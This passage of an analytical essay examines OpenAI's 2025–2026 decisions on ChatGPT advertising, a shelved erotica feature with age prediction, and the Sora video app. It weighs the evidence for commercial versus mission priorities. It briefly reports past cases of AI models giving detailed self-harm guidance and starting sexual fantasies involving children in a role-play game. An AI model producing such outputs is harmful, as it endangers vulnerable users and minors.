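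The privacy promise limits what advertisers learn about users, but OpenAI can still collect data from advertisers. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. They can, however, put a tracking pixel on their websites, a small piece of code that tells OpenAI when someone who clicked an ad buys something. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) says these signals also help it show more relevant ads. By August advertisers could also use "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means groups matched from a business's own customer records. By October they could send OpenAI sales data through three outside companies, Keys reports.

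Advertisers may still be able to infer something about a conversation. If a law firm aims an ad at people discussing divorce, it can guess that someone who clicks was discussing divorce. The guess is uncertain, because context hints are not exact and OpenAI has promised guardrails against very narrow targeting. Search advertising carries the same risk, but people often tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, so the topic may be more sensitive.

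OpenAI also expanded the information it uses to choose ads. In January it described ads based on the current conversation. When the test began 24 days later, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) also listed past chats and past interactions with ads. The settings screen included a switch for using past chats and memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user between conversations). Users can turn personalisation off, so this does not violate the principle of choice and control, but someone who had read only the January announcement would have expected OpenAI to use less of their history.

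From the start of the test, free users could opt out of ads in exchange for fewer free messages each day. Subscribers to Go, a paid plan, also see ads. Plus, the cheapest ad-free subscription, costs two and a half times as much as Go in the United States.

OpenAI originally limited the test to logged-in adults, but by May advertisers in the United States could also reach people who had not logged in, according to Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'*. This makes the protection of minors less certain. OpenAI excludes accounts that it identifies as belonging to someone under 18, based on the age on the account and an estimate of age from behaviour, but it has much less information about someone without an account. The rule on sensitive topics is also hard to apply. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions how a language model could reliably recognise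 a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions.

OpenAI reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. In August it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong. These results are encouraging but hard to assess, because OpenAI did not publish the measures or explain what would have counted as a bad result. For instance, people might rarely dismiss ads because they like them or because they scroll past them.

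The changes known so far are consistent with the wording of the five principles, and most of them give advertisers more than the January test did. A commercial-first company would also have good reason to keep ads out of answers, since users would leave if they stopped trusting ChatGPT. A rough estimate of the probability of keeping them out is 0.7 for a commercial-first company and 0.95 for a mission-first one, a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. Adding past chats, customer lists and purchase tracking within seven months seems more typical of a commercial-first company, with probabilities of perhaps 0.8 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.6. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.2, which is close to no evidence either way.

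### Slower influence on the product

Advertising could also affect ChatGPT gradually, by changing what OpenAI chooses to build. Comparing answers with and without ads would not detect this, because every user would get the altered product.

Colin Fleming, a marketing executive at OpenAI, said in August that about 20% of ChatGPT's users show "commercial intent", according to eMarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. If advertising revenue is proportional to that share, a product team that raised the share from 20% to 22% by having ChatGPT suggest more follow-up questions about things to buy would raise revenue by 10%. The team could do this without any advertiser influencing an answer, and might believe that the new suggestions were useful.

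Advertising could also influence ChatGPT's answers through training. The sycophantic update of April 2025 came partly from a reward signal that seemed harmless, and a signal that favoured commercially valuable conversations could work in a similar way. Using such a signal would break OpenAI's promise to optimise answers for what is most helpful, but outsiders would struggle to detect it. The best evidence would be internal, such as whether the teams that train ChatGPT or approve its updates see advertising revenue among their test results.

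The way OpenAI charges for ads affects these incentives. When advertisers pay for views, OpenAI earns more from longer conversations because they have room for more ads. By August, most campaigns used pay-per-click pricing or outcome-based bidding, which targets people likely to buy or sign up. These methods give OpenAI less reason to prolong idle conversation, which fits OpenAI's promise about time spent, but more reason to encourage conversations that end in a purchase.

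Advertisers are likely to press for more effective ads. Days before the $1 billion announcement, some agencies complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT (MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026)). OpenAI has tested larger images with buttons such as "shop now" (Digiday) and placements that hold several advertisers at once (MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*). In October it introduced automated edits to advertisers' headlines and images to make ads more relevant (MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026)), so it now helps write some of the ads as well as choosing where they appear. In August OpenAI also said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT.

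One restraint on advertising is that it is still a small part of OpenAI's business. Even at $3 billion a year, it would be less than a tenth of the $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI projects for 2026, so a change that raised advertising revenue but drove away subscribers could easily lose money. This restraint will weaken if advertising keeps growing faster than subscriptions.

### Whether people notice ads in chatbot replies

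*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that worked personalised advertising into its replies, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Depending on the version, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot was "just giving suggestions".

Some versions displayed a "sponsored" icon, but about half of the participants in those groups said they had not noticed it when the researchers asked about it directly. Participants also trusted the ads from GPT-4o more than those from the older model. In one GPT-4o group, 13% more of the written comments than the average across all groups showed signs that the chatbot had influenced the participant. These results rely on people's own accounts of their reactions, so they don't show how many would have bought something.

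The experiment is mainly a reason to take answer independence seriously, because it tested the kind of advertising that OpenAI has promised not to use. An ad in its own box under a finished answer should be easier to recognise than a product recommendation in the middle of one. The results are more relevant to Sponsored Agents, where the persuasion comes through conversation, and suggest that a label alone may not be enough. Newer models are considerably more capable than GPT-4o. If the difference between the two models reflects a general trend, ads in newer models' replies would be even more persuasive.

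### Zoë Hitzig's objection

Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who had worked for two years on how the company built and priced its models, resigned the week the ad test began. She explained her reasons in a New York Times essay.

Hitzig objects to basing ads on what people have told ChatGPT, though she does not think ads are unethical and accepts that AI is expensive to run. Users have confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior agenda. She thinks ads based on these conversations could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent.

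She expected the first version of the ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones would not, because the company was "building an economic engine" with strong incentives to override its own rules. She cited Facebook, which once promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes, then gradually abandoned those commitments under pressure from advertising. She also argued that OpenAI might already have started to drift from its principles, since it reportedly optimised for daily active users.

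OpenAI uses the same fact as a selling point. Its *Advertise in ChatGPT* tells businesses that people share "richer context" in ChatGPT, and that this makes advertising more relevant and personal. Several of the people in charge also came from Facebook's parent company, Meta. They include Awan and Benji Shomair, who both lead monetisation according to Williamson's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, and David Dugan, who runs advertising sales. Their background is weak evidence for Hitzig's prediction, because any company starting a large advertising business would recruit from the few that already have one.

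Hitzig proposed three alternatives:

- **Cross-subsidy.** Businesses that use AI to do valuable work once done by employees would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telephone companies similarly pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas.
- **Binding oversight.** OpenAI could run ads, but a board of independent experts and users' representatives would decide which conversational data it may use for them.
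- **Independent control of data.** A trust or cooperative would hold users' data and have a legal duty to act in their interests. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, does this for its members' health records.

A cross-subsidy looks affordable at present. If OpenAI earns about $34 billion in 2026 from everything except ads, it could replace $2 billion of annual ad revenue by raising its other revenue about 6%, or $3 billion by raising it about 9%, provided few customers left. This would become harder if ad revenue grew to many times its present size, as OpenAI presumably hopes. Rival AI companies could also undercut a surcharge unless they had to impose one too.

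Binding oversight addresses Hitzig's worry most directly, because OpenAI could keep the advertising revenue but couldn't change the rules on its own. The company would lose some freedom to experiment, and any oversight board would need access to its systems to be effective. A data trust would be more complicated, since ChatGPT needs to process people's conversations to respond, but the trust could be limited to controlling how those conversations are used for advertising.

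OpenAI generally defends advertising by saying that it widens access and stays separate from answers. At Davos in January, a few weeks before Hitzig resigned, Friar argued that OpenAI's mission is to benefit people in general, not only those who can pay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026) reports that she said in the same remarks that the company needed a strong business model to achieve this. In later announcements, OpenAI has repeated that conversations stay private and that users remain in control.

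This defence answers the claim that ads are bad for free users now. It does less to answer Hitzig, who also wants broad access but worries about what OpenAI will do when its promises become expensive to keep. Since she wrote, OpenAI has expanded its use of data and its ad formats without breaking the principles as written. She predicted this for the early period, but a company that meant to keep its promises would behave the same way. Facebook's changes took years, so ten months is too short to tell whether OpenAI will keep its promises.

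### What advertising pays for

OpenAI's case for access depends partly on how much ads earn per user. On 31 August, ads had an annualised run rate of $1 billion and ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users, so ads were earning less than $1 per user per year. With about 1.2 billion users, the December figures work out at $1.67 per user before the holidays and $2.50 after Cyber Monday. Excluding all 100 million paying subscribers would raise these amounts by only about 9%. A Plus subscription brings in $240 a year, as much as ads earn from 96 average users even at the Cyber Monday rate.

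These averages include children and people in countries without ads, so a typical American adult on the free tier probably brings in more. If a short text reply costs OpenAI a tenth of a cent, $1 a year pays for nearly three replies a day, and $2.50 pays for almost seven. If a reply costs a whole cent, even $2.50 a year pays for fewer than five a week. The access argument is plausible for simple text questions, but much weaker for images, long research tasks and the most capable models.

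It is less clear what free users have received in return. OpenAI said in January that ads would let more people use ChatGPT "with fewer usage limits". In February, free users who accepted ads got more messages than those who opted out. OpenAI may have raised the limit for people with ads or lowered it for people without them, and only the first would be a benefit of advertising. Comparing both limits with the one that applied before 9 February would show which it did.

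The most substantial change came in August, when OpenAI made text chats on the free tier unlimited. Advertising revenue was then approaching a run rate of $1 billion and may have helped pay for the change. Cheaper computing and competition from other chatbots could also explain it. Unlimited chats help people who can't afford a subscription, but they also create more places to show ads, so a company that put commercial goals first would have had reason to offer them too.

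The Go tier fits the access argument least well. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI first tried Go in India in August 2025, months before the tier had ads. An American subscriber now pays $96 a year. Even if ads earned four times the Cyber Monday average from each Go subscriber, they would add only about $10 to that. OpenAI could remove the ads and raise the price modestly, but people would then have less reason to upgrade to Plus.

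## Sexual content for verified adults

Altman promised in October 2025 that ChatGPT would write erotica for adults. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026, so, unlike advertising, it never reached users. The company had argued over sexual uses of its models five years earlier.

### Replika and the 2021 ban

In 2020 OpenAI sold access to its language model to outside developers, including the makers of the companion app Replika. Some OpenAI staff had worried about users' dependence on the app. Artem Rodichev, then head of AI at Replika, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexually charged exchanges were common. The dependence became obvious when Replika began charging for erotic messages and distraught users complained on social media.

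Gretchen Krueger, the policy researcher who later said that OpenAI had foreseen some of the harm to users, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, Krueger and others argued that supplying Replika was risky, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

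Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI that spring, traces the ban to another customer. In an essay reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he describes a text-based role-playing game whose stories often turned into sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions. The AI sometimes started these fantasies itself. One analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. Both customers may have contributed to the ban.

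Adler writes that the staff worried about how attached users became to chatbots and lacked the tools to manage erotic use safely, but did not object to erotica itself. By Adler's account, OpenAI meant the ban to last until it had those tools, so the question in 2025 was whether it had them.

### Altman's promise and the delays

OpenAI began to relax its position in February 2025, when it revised the Model Spec to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, reports that the company called this a move away from "AI paternalism". OpenAI also said it was exploring a "grown-up mode", but would keep a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn, according to a passage quoted on its developer forum in *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*

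On 14 October Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without such problems (404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*). He wrote that the company had now mitigated the serious issues, so it would relax most restrictions and in December allow "erotica for verified adults". When the post drew criticism, he compared the plan to age limits on R-rated films and added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

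Altman had not warned his staff, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes their frustration at the timing. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside researchers who would advise it on healthy uses of ChatGPT. OpenAI later said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users, so Altman had set a launch date before getting its advice.

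In December Fidji Simo moved the expected launch to the first quarter of 2026 (NDTV's *OpenAI Brings Age Prediction On ChatGPT To Reduce Exposure To Adult Content*). In early March OpenAI postponed it again without giving a date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", such as intelligence and personalisation, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026).

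At that point OpenAI still planned to launch a limited version that would produce text but no explicit images, audio or video (Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*). On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) adds that the company planned long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. OpenAI announced the closure of Sora in the same week.

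OpenAI does not appear to have revived the plan since. In September, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that the plan had no launch date but had not been cancelled, and that ChatGPT could still refuse sexually explicit requests. On its help page about age checks, OpenAI tells adults that proving their age removes the protections for teenagers, but it does not mention erotica.

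### Age prediction

OpenAI's approach relied on age prediction, software that estimates from a user's behaviour whether they are under 18. It did not rely on identity checks for everyone, although Altman's phrase "verified adults" suggests that all users would have had to prove their age.

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on 20 January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals the system uses, including the age a user gives, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. If the prediction is uncertain, the system applies the restrictions for teenagers. An adult restricted by mistake can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, by taking a live selfie or, in some countries, uploading a government ID. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within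 seven days and doesn't pass it to OpenAI.

This fallback corrects only the mistake of treating an adult as a teenager, because it relies on the user to object, and a teenager whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has good reason not to.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would have been misclassified. Many would never have asked for erotica, but if one in ten had (an illustrative assumption), about 1.2 million would have gained access. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

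OpenAI could let fewer minors through by requiring stronger signs that someone is an adult, but it would then misjudge more adults. This example assumes 100 million minors and 800 million adults. Apart from the 12%, all the error rates are invented:

| Evidence of adulthood required | Minors classed as adults | Adults classed as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12% (12 million) | 3% (24 million) |
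| Moderate | 5% (5 million) | 10% (80 million) |
| Strong | 1% (1 million) | 25% (200 million) |

The company could have avoided most of this problem by offering erotica only to people who had passed a Persona check. Some teenagers would still have borrowed an adult's account, but the 12% error would have mattered much less. The audience would have been smaller, because many adults would not want to show their face or passport to read erotica. It is unclear whether OpenAI considered this.

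Shelving erotica did not fix the errors in age prediction. A teenager whom the software classifies as an adult still misses the protections in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI may have improved the system since the 12% measurement, but its explanations of how age prediction works do not include a current error rate.

### Adults' freedom and the risk of dependence

One argument for the feature is that adults have a right to choose. Written erotica is legal in most countries and easy to buy, and a general ban restricts every adult to protect a minority. Many people also want the feature. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) cites an estimate by Zilan Qian of Oxford University's China Policy Lab that 29 million people actively use chatbots designed for romantic or sexual bonding. About one in five American adults has used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner, according to a survey in Axios'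 *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). If ChatGPT refuses these users, some will go to smaller companies that may take less care.

When OpenAI briefed the Expert Council in January 2026, its members unanimously opposed the plan. They warned that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member cited users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The council could only advise, and OpenAI had already told it that the plan would go ahead.

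OpenAI's employees raised further risks, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and less time for real relationships. When the company's engineers trained models on data that included sexual content, the models also produced scenarios involving incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

Altman's comparison with films misses the council's main concern. Unlike a film, a chatbot responds to the individual user, can remember earlier conversations and is available at any hour. OpenAI had estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. If erotica had raised that share to a hypothetical 0.2%, another 400,000 of 800 million users would have been affected.

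Nobody had good evidence about how large the effect would be. The council relied on its members' expertise and on individual cases, while Altman offered little support for the claim that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. Adler complained that OpenAI published its figures on psychosis and suicidal thoughts without earlier figures for comparison, so outsiders could not tell whether users were doing better. By OpenAI's own measure, the October update had improved ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, but better replies do not show that users were less attached. According to Adler, users' attachment was the concern behind the 2021 ban.

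A launch would also have been hard to undo. Replika stopped allowing erotic role play in February 2023, and Lincoln Daily News' *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* describes a man whose companion in the app, whom he had "married", suddenly rebuffed him. OpenAI had seen similar distress among users when it replaced GPT-4o. These cases support doing the research before a launch, as OpenAI now says it will.

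### How much OpenAI could have earned

Critics saw the plan as a way to make money. Qian told O'Brien that OpenAI was not earning much from subscriptions, so erotic content would bring "quick money". Abram Brown of The Information expected the plan to raise subscriptions and engagement in the short term, which would help a company with rising costs and a possible share offering ahead.

Altman's own remarks are better evidence. In August 2025 the video journalist Cleo Abram asked him to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. He said OpenAI could do many things that would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goal, and his example was that it had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. Erotic text is not an avatar, so he did not strictly contradict himself two months later. But he clearly understood that sexual products could increase growth in ways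 that were bad for users. The Wall Street Journal reported that he also suggested erotica would raise growth and revenue.

OpenAI had an internal forecast for advertising, but no comparable figure for erotica has become public. Replika gives a rough idea of the market in early 2023, when it had 250,000 paying subscribers and charged $69.99 a year. That comes to about $17.5 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. On a more generous estimate, if 5% of Qian's 29 million users had bought ChatGPT Plus at $240 a year, OpenAI would have earned another $348 million, or 2.7% of its 2025 revenue and about 1% of its projected 2026 revenue.

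Erotica might have been more valuable for keeping existing customers. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI could be trying to keep its market share while attracting users from services such as Replika. Turley's Code Orange came in the same month as Altman's post, but no published evidence links the two, and a December launch would have had little time to contribute before Code Orange's end-of-year deadline.

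Sexual content also has commercial costs. Civitai, a site for AI-generated art, allowed it from the start, and credit card processors later pressured the site over abuse. When Civitai blocked deepfakes of real people in 2025, engagement fell. OpenAI had more to lose because it was seeking business customers as well as consumers. A desire for growth probably contributed to Altman's promise, but the likely income from erotica was too small to be an important source of funding for OpenAI.

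### Why OpenAI retreated

OpenAI's official explanation, that other work mattered more to more users, is plausible. TechSpot describes a wider shift towards products for businesses and away from what the company called "side quests". The explanation is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because both a commercially driven company and a mission-driven one would put a popular improvement ahead of a niche feature.

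The investors' objections suggest that OpenAI had commercial motives for dropping erotica. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". According to Axios, investors became alarmed after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, generated child sexual abuse material. OpenAI had also just listed the lawsuits over users' deaths among the top risks to its business. A company that cared only about profit could have dropped erotica for these reasons alone.

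The retreat would be better evidence that OpenAI puts its mission first if advisers and employees changed the decision, but the timing suggests they were not the main cause. The council objected in January, yet OpenAI kept working on the feature, and in March it told the Wall Street Journal that "getting the experience right will take more time" (Tangermann, in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*). The warnings about dependence were not new by late March, so something else probably prompted the retreat. Still, the council's objections may have made it easier for investors to persuade OpenAI, and the trouble with filtering and age prediction gave everyone a reason to wait.

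In January, before the retreat, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed the plan. The company cited an allegation that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised (The American Bazaar). Because the facts are disputed, the firing is not a sound basis for judging how OpenAI treats dissent.

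A shelved plan is weaker evidence of priorities than a launched product. Altman could announce erotica in a single post before anyone had settled how it would work. A launch would have shown whether OpenAI required identity checks, how it limited long conversations, and what it did when the first signs of harm appeared. OpenAI also gave up only uncertain and probably modest income by stopping early, and it can still revive the plan.

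The episode does offer some evidence that OpenAI puts commercial goals first, because it set a date before consulting its council and then pressed on against the council's unanimous advice. A commercial-first company might have gone that far with probability 0.5 and a mission-first company with probability 0.25, a likelihood ratio of 2. A commercial-first company might then have shelved the plan with probability 0.6, given the investors' doubts, and a mission-first company with probability 0.8, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.5, the same as in the earlier illustration for launching advertising. The ratio would fall below 1 if internal records showed that the council's warnings were the deciding reason for shelving the plan.

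## The Sora video app

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for watching, making and sharing short AI-generated videos, on 30 September 2025. It announced the app's closure on 24 March 2026, the day before news broke that it had shelved erotica. Generating video takes far more computing power than generating text, so the app competed for chips with ChatGPT, OpenAI's business products and its research.

### How the app worked

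OpenAI first used the name Sora for a model it previewed in February 2024, which turns written descriptions into video. The app ran on that model's successor, Sora 2, which also produces matching speech and sound. The app was free at first, but users needed an iPhone and an invitation, and had to be in the United States or Canada. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), they could make 10-second clips from a written prompt or a photo with no people in it. Other users could remix the clips and scroll through them in a vertical feed like TikTok's.

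The main attraction was a feature called cameos. A user made a short video and audio recording, which OpenAI used to check their identity and capture their face and voice. The user could then appear in any scene and let chosen people use their likeness. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised that people could withdraw this permission at any time and see every video that included them, even other users' drafts. OpenAI renamed cameos "characters" after a legal dispute with Cameo, an existing platform, according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App Following Six Months of Controversy*.

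By default, the feed favoured people the user followed or interacted with, and videos likely to inspire the user to make something. Users could also describe in ordinary words what they wanted to see. OpenAI wrote in *Sora 2 is here* that it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and had designed the app for creation rather than consumption. Its later explanation, *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), listed the information the ranking could use, including views, likes, comments, remixes, the user's general location and, unless the user switched it off, their ChatGPT history.

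Most social networks collect similar information, so the important difference is what their ranking software is designed to maximise. Suppose one clip has a 6% chance of prompting a remix and a 40% chance of being watched to the end, while another has chances of 1% and 90%. Software designed to maximise remixes would show the first clip, while software designed to maximise viewing would show the second. OpenAI described its aim for the feed but did not publish the ranking weights, so outsiders could not check how closely the feed followed that aim.

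OpenAI also announced direct protections against compulsive use. The app would periodically ask users about their wellbeing and offer to adjust their feed. Continuous scrolling was limited by default for teenagers but not for adults, and parents could change their teenager's limit or turn off personalisation.

According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview with the app's developers, nearly all users made a video on their first day and 70% did so when they returned. This suggests Sora was less passive than most video apps, although someone who made one clip and watched a hundred still counted as a creator.

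### Altman's conditions for keeping Sora

Altman, in *Sora 2*, an essay published on launch day, wrote that OpenAI felt "some trepidation" because it knew how addictive such a service could become. He described the worst case as everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed", a stream of low-quality AI content that reinforcement learning has tuned to hold people's attention. He set out four principles:

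- Most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better.
- Users should be able to control their feed.
- The app should make it easy and rewarding for everyone to create.
- It should help users achieve their long-term goals.

OpenAI attached consequences only to the first principle. If Sora did not meet it, the company would make significant changes, and if it could not fix the problem, it would discontinue the service.

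Few companies promise to close a product that makes people's lives worse. But the result of the test would depend on which users OpenAI asked. Suppose a million people try the app and 400,000 still use it six months later. If 60% of those who stayed feel better off, but only 20% of those who left do, Sora passes if OpenAI asks only current users but fails if it asks everyone who tried the app, because only 360,000 of them, or 36%, feel better off. Altman did not specify which group he meant. The test also left out people who never used Sora but appeared in its videos, and Sora could pass even if a minority of users had a serious problem.

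Altman also made an exception to the fourth principle. He wrote that if users truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help them, because it did not want to be paternalistic about how people spend their time.

### Researchers' doubts and Altman's reply

Some OpenAI researchers publicly expressed doubts about the app. John Hallman wrote that "AI-based feeds are scary" and admitted he was uneasy about the launch, though he thought the team had worked hard on a responsible design. Boaz Barak, also a Harvard professor, felt both excitement and dread. According to KnowTechie, he warned that it was too soon for OpenAI to congratulate itself on avoiding the mistakes of Facebook and TikTok. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s Sora app raises tension between mission and profit* reports that other current and former researchers worried that the app diverged from the company's nonprofit mission.

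Many outsiders agreed. One person on X contrasted Altman's requests for vast sums to cure cancer with the launch of "AI slop videos". Altman replied that OpenAI needed the capital mostly to build AI that can do science, and that almost all its research effort went into AGI. Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* quotes him adding that it was also nice to make people smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need".

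OpenAI later defended advertising in the same way, but the argument was weaker for Sora because the app itself used a lot of the computing power that OpenAI wanted to pay for. At launch, the company's only plan for revenue was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded capacity. Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* (2025) pointed out that an instant meme maker seemed at odds with an essay Altman had written a month earlier about OpenAI's need for more computing power. Sora could have earned more later by showing ads, and AP (2026) described the app as an attempt to capture the attention, and potentially the advertising dollars, that short videos attract.

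Altman explained his thinking more fully a week after the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. He compared OpenAI to an investor betting on a series of start-ups, all of them internal, and gave Sora as an example. He also said building enough infrastructure was "brutally difficult" and he had to turn down dozens of product ideas. Sora was therefore a bet he had chosen over others. An investor in start-ups can lose only the money invested, which is a good reason to try risky ideas, but if a video app goes wrong, some of the losses fall on people who never agreed to the bet, such as those whose faces appear in fake videos.

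### Copyright and deepfakes

OpenAI said it would block recognisable public figures unless they had agreed to appear, but studios had to ask it to exclude their characters. Before the launch, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would not accept a single request covering all of a studio's or artist's work. *Sora and The Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes that report and argues that OpenAI should have asked permission first, or at least made it easy to refuse. Early users found that the app blocked Disney's characters and many others from big studios, but protected smaller companies' characters less reliably.

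The Motion Picture Association, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the actor Bryan Cranston objected. OpenAI then changed its copyright controls and offered creators a way to earn money in the app. It also restricted videos of public figures such as Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers, but only after an outcry from their families' estates and the union, according to AP. In November 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, arguing that the company had rushed it out to get ahead of competitors (Fortune (2025)).

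OpenAI could have foreseen these complaints, since anyone testing the app would have tried famous characters and dead celebrities. Users were also pressing it to loosen restrictions. On 9 October Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, promised "fixes to overmoderation" in a post celebrating the app's first million downloads (BGR, *Sora Reaches 1M Downloads On iPhone Faster Than ChatGPT*, 2025).

By March 2026 OpenAI had loosened one of its original protections. At launch, users could not make a video from a photo with people in it. OpenAI wrote in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that users could now upload photos of family and friends if they stated that everyone shown had consented. Cameos required a recording from the person who would appear, but the new feature relied on the uploader's word. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos and watermarked them when users shared them, which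 would limit some kinds of abuse but could not establish that anyone had consented.

### Downloads and revenue

The widely reported figures for Sora's downloads and in-app purchases are estimates by Appfigures, a company that tracks mobile apps:

| Month | Downloads (iPhone and Android) | In-app purchases |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5 million | Not reported |
| November 2025 | 3.2 to 3.3 million | Not reported |
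| December 2025 | 2.2 million | $540,000 |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million | $367,000 |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million | Not reported |

The monthly downloads up to January come from Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*, the February figure from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app*, and the spending from ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*. Purchases had totaled about $2.1 million by the time OpenAI announced the closure. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down TikTok-Like Sora App* (2026) adds that most of this money was for extra video generations.

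Sora's downloads peaked at 3.3 million in November, but 1.4 million of those were of the Android version, which OpenAI released that month, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot*. iPhone downloads had already fallen from nearly 2.7 million in the app's first month to 1.9 million. Downloads count only new users, but the Wall Street Journal found that the number of people using the app also fell, from a peak of about a million to around 500,000, and that Sora cost OpenAI roughly $1 million a day (The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*).

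In-app purchases averaged about $12,000 a day, so almost six months of them would have covered only about two days of that cost. However, *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that most of Sora's revenue came from ChatGPT subscribers, whose plans included longer or better videos. It is hard to tell how many of them subscribed because of Sora.

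A loss of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, or about 1% of OpenAI's projected revenue for 2026. OpenAI could have covered that loss for some time if it had thought Sora would eventually succeed.

### The Disney agreement

In December 2025 Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year agreement that would let Sora's users make videos with more than 200 Disney characters. Disney pledged to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and planned to show selected videos on Disney+. Fortune's *AI plot twist* (2026) reported that OpenAI's rights to the characters were exclusive. According to a source cited in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, Disney also agreed to become a major customer for OpenAI's models and to give ChatGPT to its employees.

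The agreement ended when OpenAI closed Sora, before any money had been paid. *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that Disney learned of the closure less than an hour before the public did. Altman said he had warned Disney's current and former chief executives, and that the companies were still discussing other ways to work together.

Walking away from Disney probably hurt OpenAI's reputation more than its finances, since other partners now had reason to wonder how long its products would last. The $1 billion it gave up was an investment, not revenue, and was less than 1% of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised early in 2026.

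### Why OpenAI closed the app

OpenAI announced the closure in a four-sentence post. The app went offline on 26 April, and the company scheduled the API, which outside developers used to access the model, to close on 24 September. It also dropped a plan to put video generation into ChatGPT.

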